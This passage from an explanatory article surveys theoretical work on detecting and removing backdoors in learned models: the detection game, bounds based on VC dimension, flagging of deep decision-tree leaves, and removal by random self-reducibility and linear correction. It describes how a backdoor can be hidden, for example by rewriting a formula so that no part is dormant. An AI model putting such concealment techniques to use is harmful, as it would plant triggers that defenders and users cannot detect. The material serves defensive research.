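3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

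The defender has a full description of the function and can generate more random inputs to run through it. The defender must decide whether a particular input is suspect, but does not have to name any units or judge the model without seeing a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because some backdoors are undetectable when the defender has only the model.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. The functions with one special input have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any one input 0 or 1, but none of them labels two inputs 1. For a class with VC dimension d, the defender can win with probability

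max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ means that the expression is exact up to a constant factor. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d. In that case, the attacker can hide a change only by choosing a function that is unusual for its class.

The defence labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from this sample and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. The sample has to be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree. Because a small sample can produce a wrong prediction, the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

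If ε is one in a million and d is 1,000, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, so each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input that the attacker changed. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 3 × 1,000 / 200,000, or 1.5%.

This guarantee is weak for real networks. If a backdoored network's accuracy is half a percentage point below the original's, the two must disagree on at least 0.5% of ordinary images, so the guarantee is useful only if the VC dimension d is well below 200. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The trigger in the game is also a single, randomly chosen input, unlike a sticker that works on any stop sign.

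Limits on computing time make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Some classes that can't be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. These circuits are general enough that an attacker can scramble how they work, so that even a defender who has the triggered input can't recognise it.

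### Looking inside the function

Decision trees show how examining a model's internal workings can be better than relearning. A decision tree branches on one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues only need to flag inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose a tree with 1,000 leaves is backdoored, and the backdoored tree may differ from the original on at most one input in 2^40. The trigger reaches one leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. If the depths of these leaves added up to less than 40, more than one input in 2^40 would reach both, so at least one of them must be 20 or more questions deep. It is almost certainly the one in the backdoored tree, because the trigger is random with respect to the original. A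 random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, so it reaches one of the original's 1,000 leaves at that depth less than 0.1% of the time.

Like h2 in the toy classifier, the deep leaf is a part that the model almost never uses on random inputs. But even a simple function can have a backdoor without such a part. Christiano and colleagues describe an example by Thomas Read in which a healthy formula outputs 1 only if the last two bits of its input are both 1. The backdoored version also outputs 1 if every bit except the last is 1. With 31 bits, the two formulas differ on one of about two billion inputs.

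The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that checks whether the first 30 bits are all 1. This part is active on about one in a billion random inputs, so a search for dormant parts would find it. Read found another way to write the same function in which every gate (each "and" or "or") receives each possible combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so no gate is dormant and none receives a rare combination when the trigger appears.

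Both formulas give the same output for every input, but only one has a distinct part to find. The rescaling trick from earlier sections has a similar effect on unit scores in networks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence could rewrite a formula before inspecting it, but they have no general method for this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the search. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. Their method uses random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s for answering one question by asking random ones.

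Suppose a supplier provides a program that should return the last two digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 99, but has planted a wrong answer at x = 42 only. A defender who wants the correct answer for 42 picks a random number, say 15, and runs the program on 42 + 15 = 57 and on 15. The outputs are 99 and 5, and their difference, 94, is correct because 7 × 42 = 294. Each input is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so at most 2% of attempts include the corrupted one. Repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the defender never learns that 42 was corrupted.

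To say what it means to remove a backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a collection of clean models that the defender would trust, defined without reference to the supplied model. A removal method is secure if, for every supplied model with an error rate of at most ε₀, two conditions hold:

- The resulting model has an error rate of at most ε₁.
- The result is essentially the same as a random draw from the clean collection.

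The second condition means that the attacker has almost no influence on the result. The result may still be wrong for some inputs, since clean models make mistakes too. The defender can check the supplied model's accuracy with a few labelled examples. The only security assumption is that the true relationship between inputs and labels has a suitable structure that the attacker can't control.

One result covers functions of yes-or-no inputs that consist of a limited number of sizeable terms, including shallow decision trees. If the supplied model is accurate enough, the same terms stand out whichever model the attacker chose. The defender identifies these terms by querying the model, then estimates their weights from independent labelled data to build a complete clean model. This takes a moderate amount of time for decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of inputs.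 Researchers conjecture that learning such functions from random examples alone takes longer.

Another method corrects a model's outputs one at a time when the true relationship between inputs and outputs is close to linear. For an input x*, the program picks two random points on a straight line through x*, gets the model's outputs at both, and estimates the output at x* by fitting a line to them. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point, considered alone, is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so an attacker gains little by corrupting the model's outputs near x*.

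Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, lacks this protection. It combines the model's answers to inputs near x*, and an attacker can corrupt all of those answers without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy.

The linear method needs no labelled examples, but it magnifies small errors. Suppose the two points are 8 and 10 units from x*, with true values of 26 and 30. The line gives 10 at x*. If the model returns 26.1 instead of 26, the line gives 10.5, so an error of 0.1 has become 0.5. With n input values, the guarantee limits the cleaned answer's error to δ only if the model's error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the model's error on most inputs would have to be more than 60,000 times smaller than δ. The magnification grows much faster for curved relationships described by polynomials.

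When the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the linear method reduces the magnification and prevents the attacker from shifting the average answer. It needs some labelled examples.

These guarantees are far from covering a photograph classifier, because they assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which photographs are not, and that labels depend on inputs in simple ways. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If the labels have no structure, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the input in question, and removing a backdoor takes about as much data as training a new model. The researchers treat the supplied model as a black box, and leave open whether access to its weights would help and whether common real-world data has enough structure for the approach to work.
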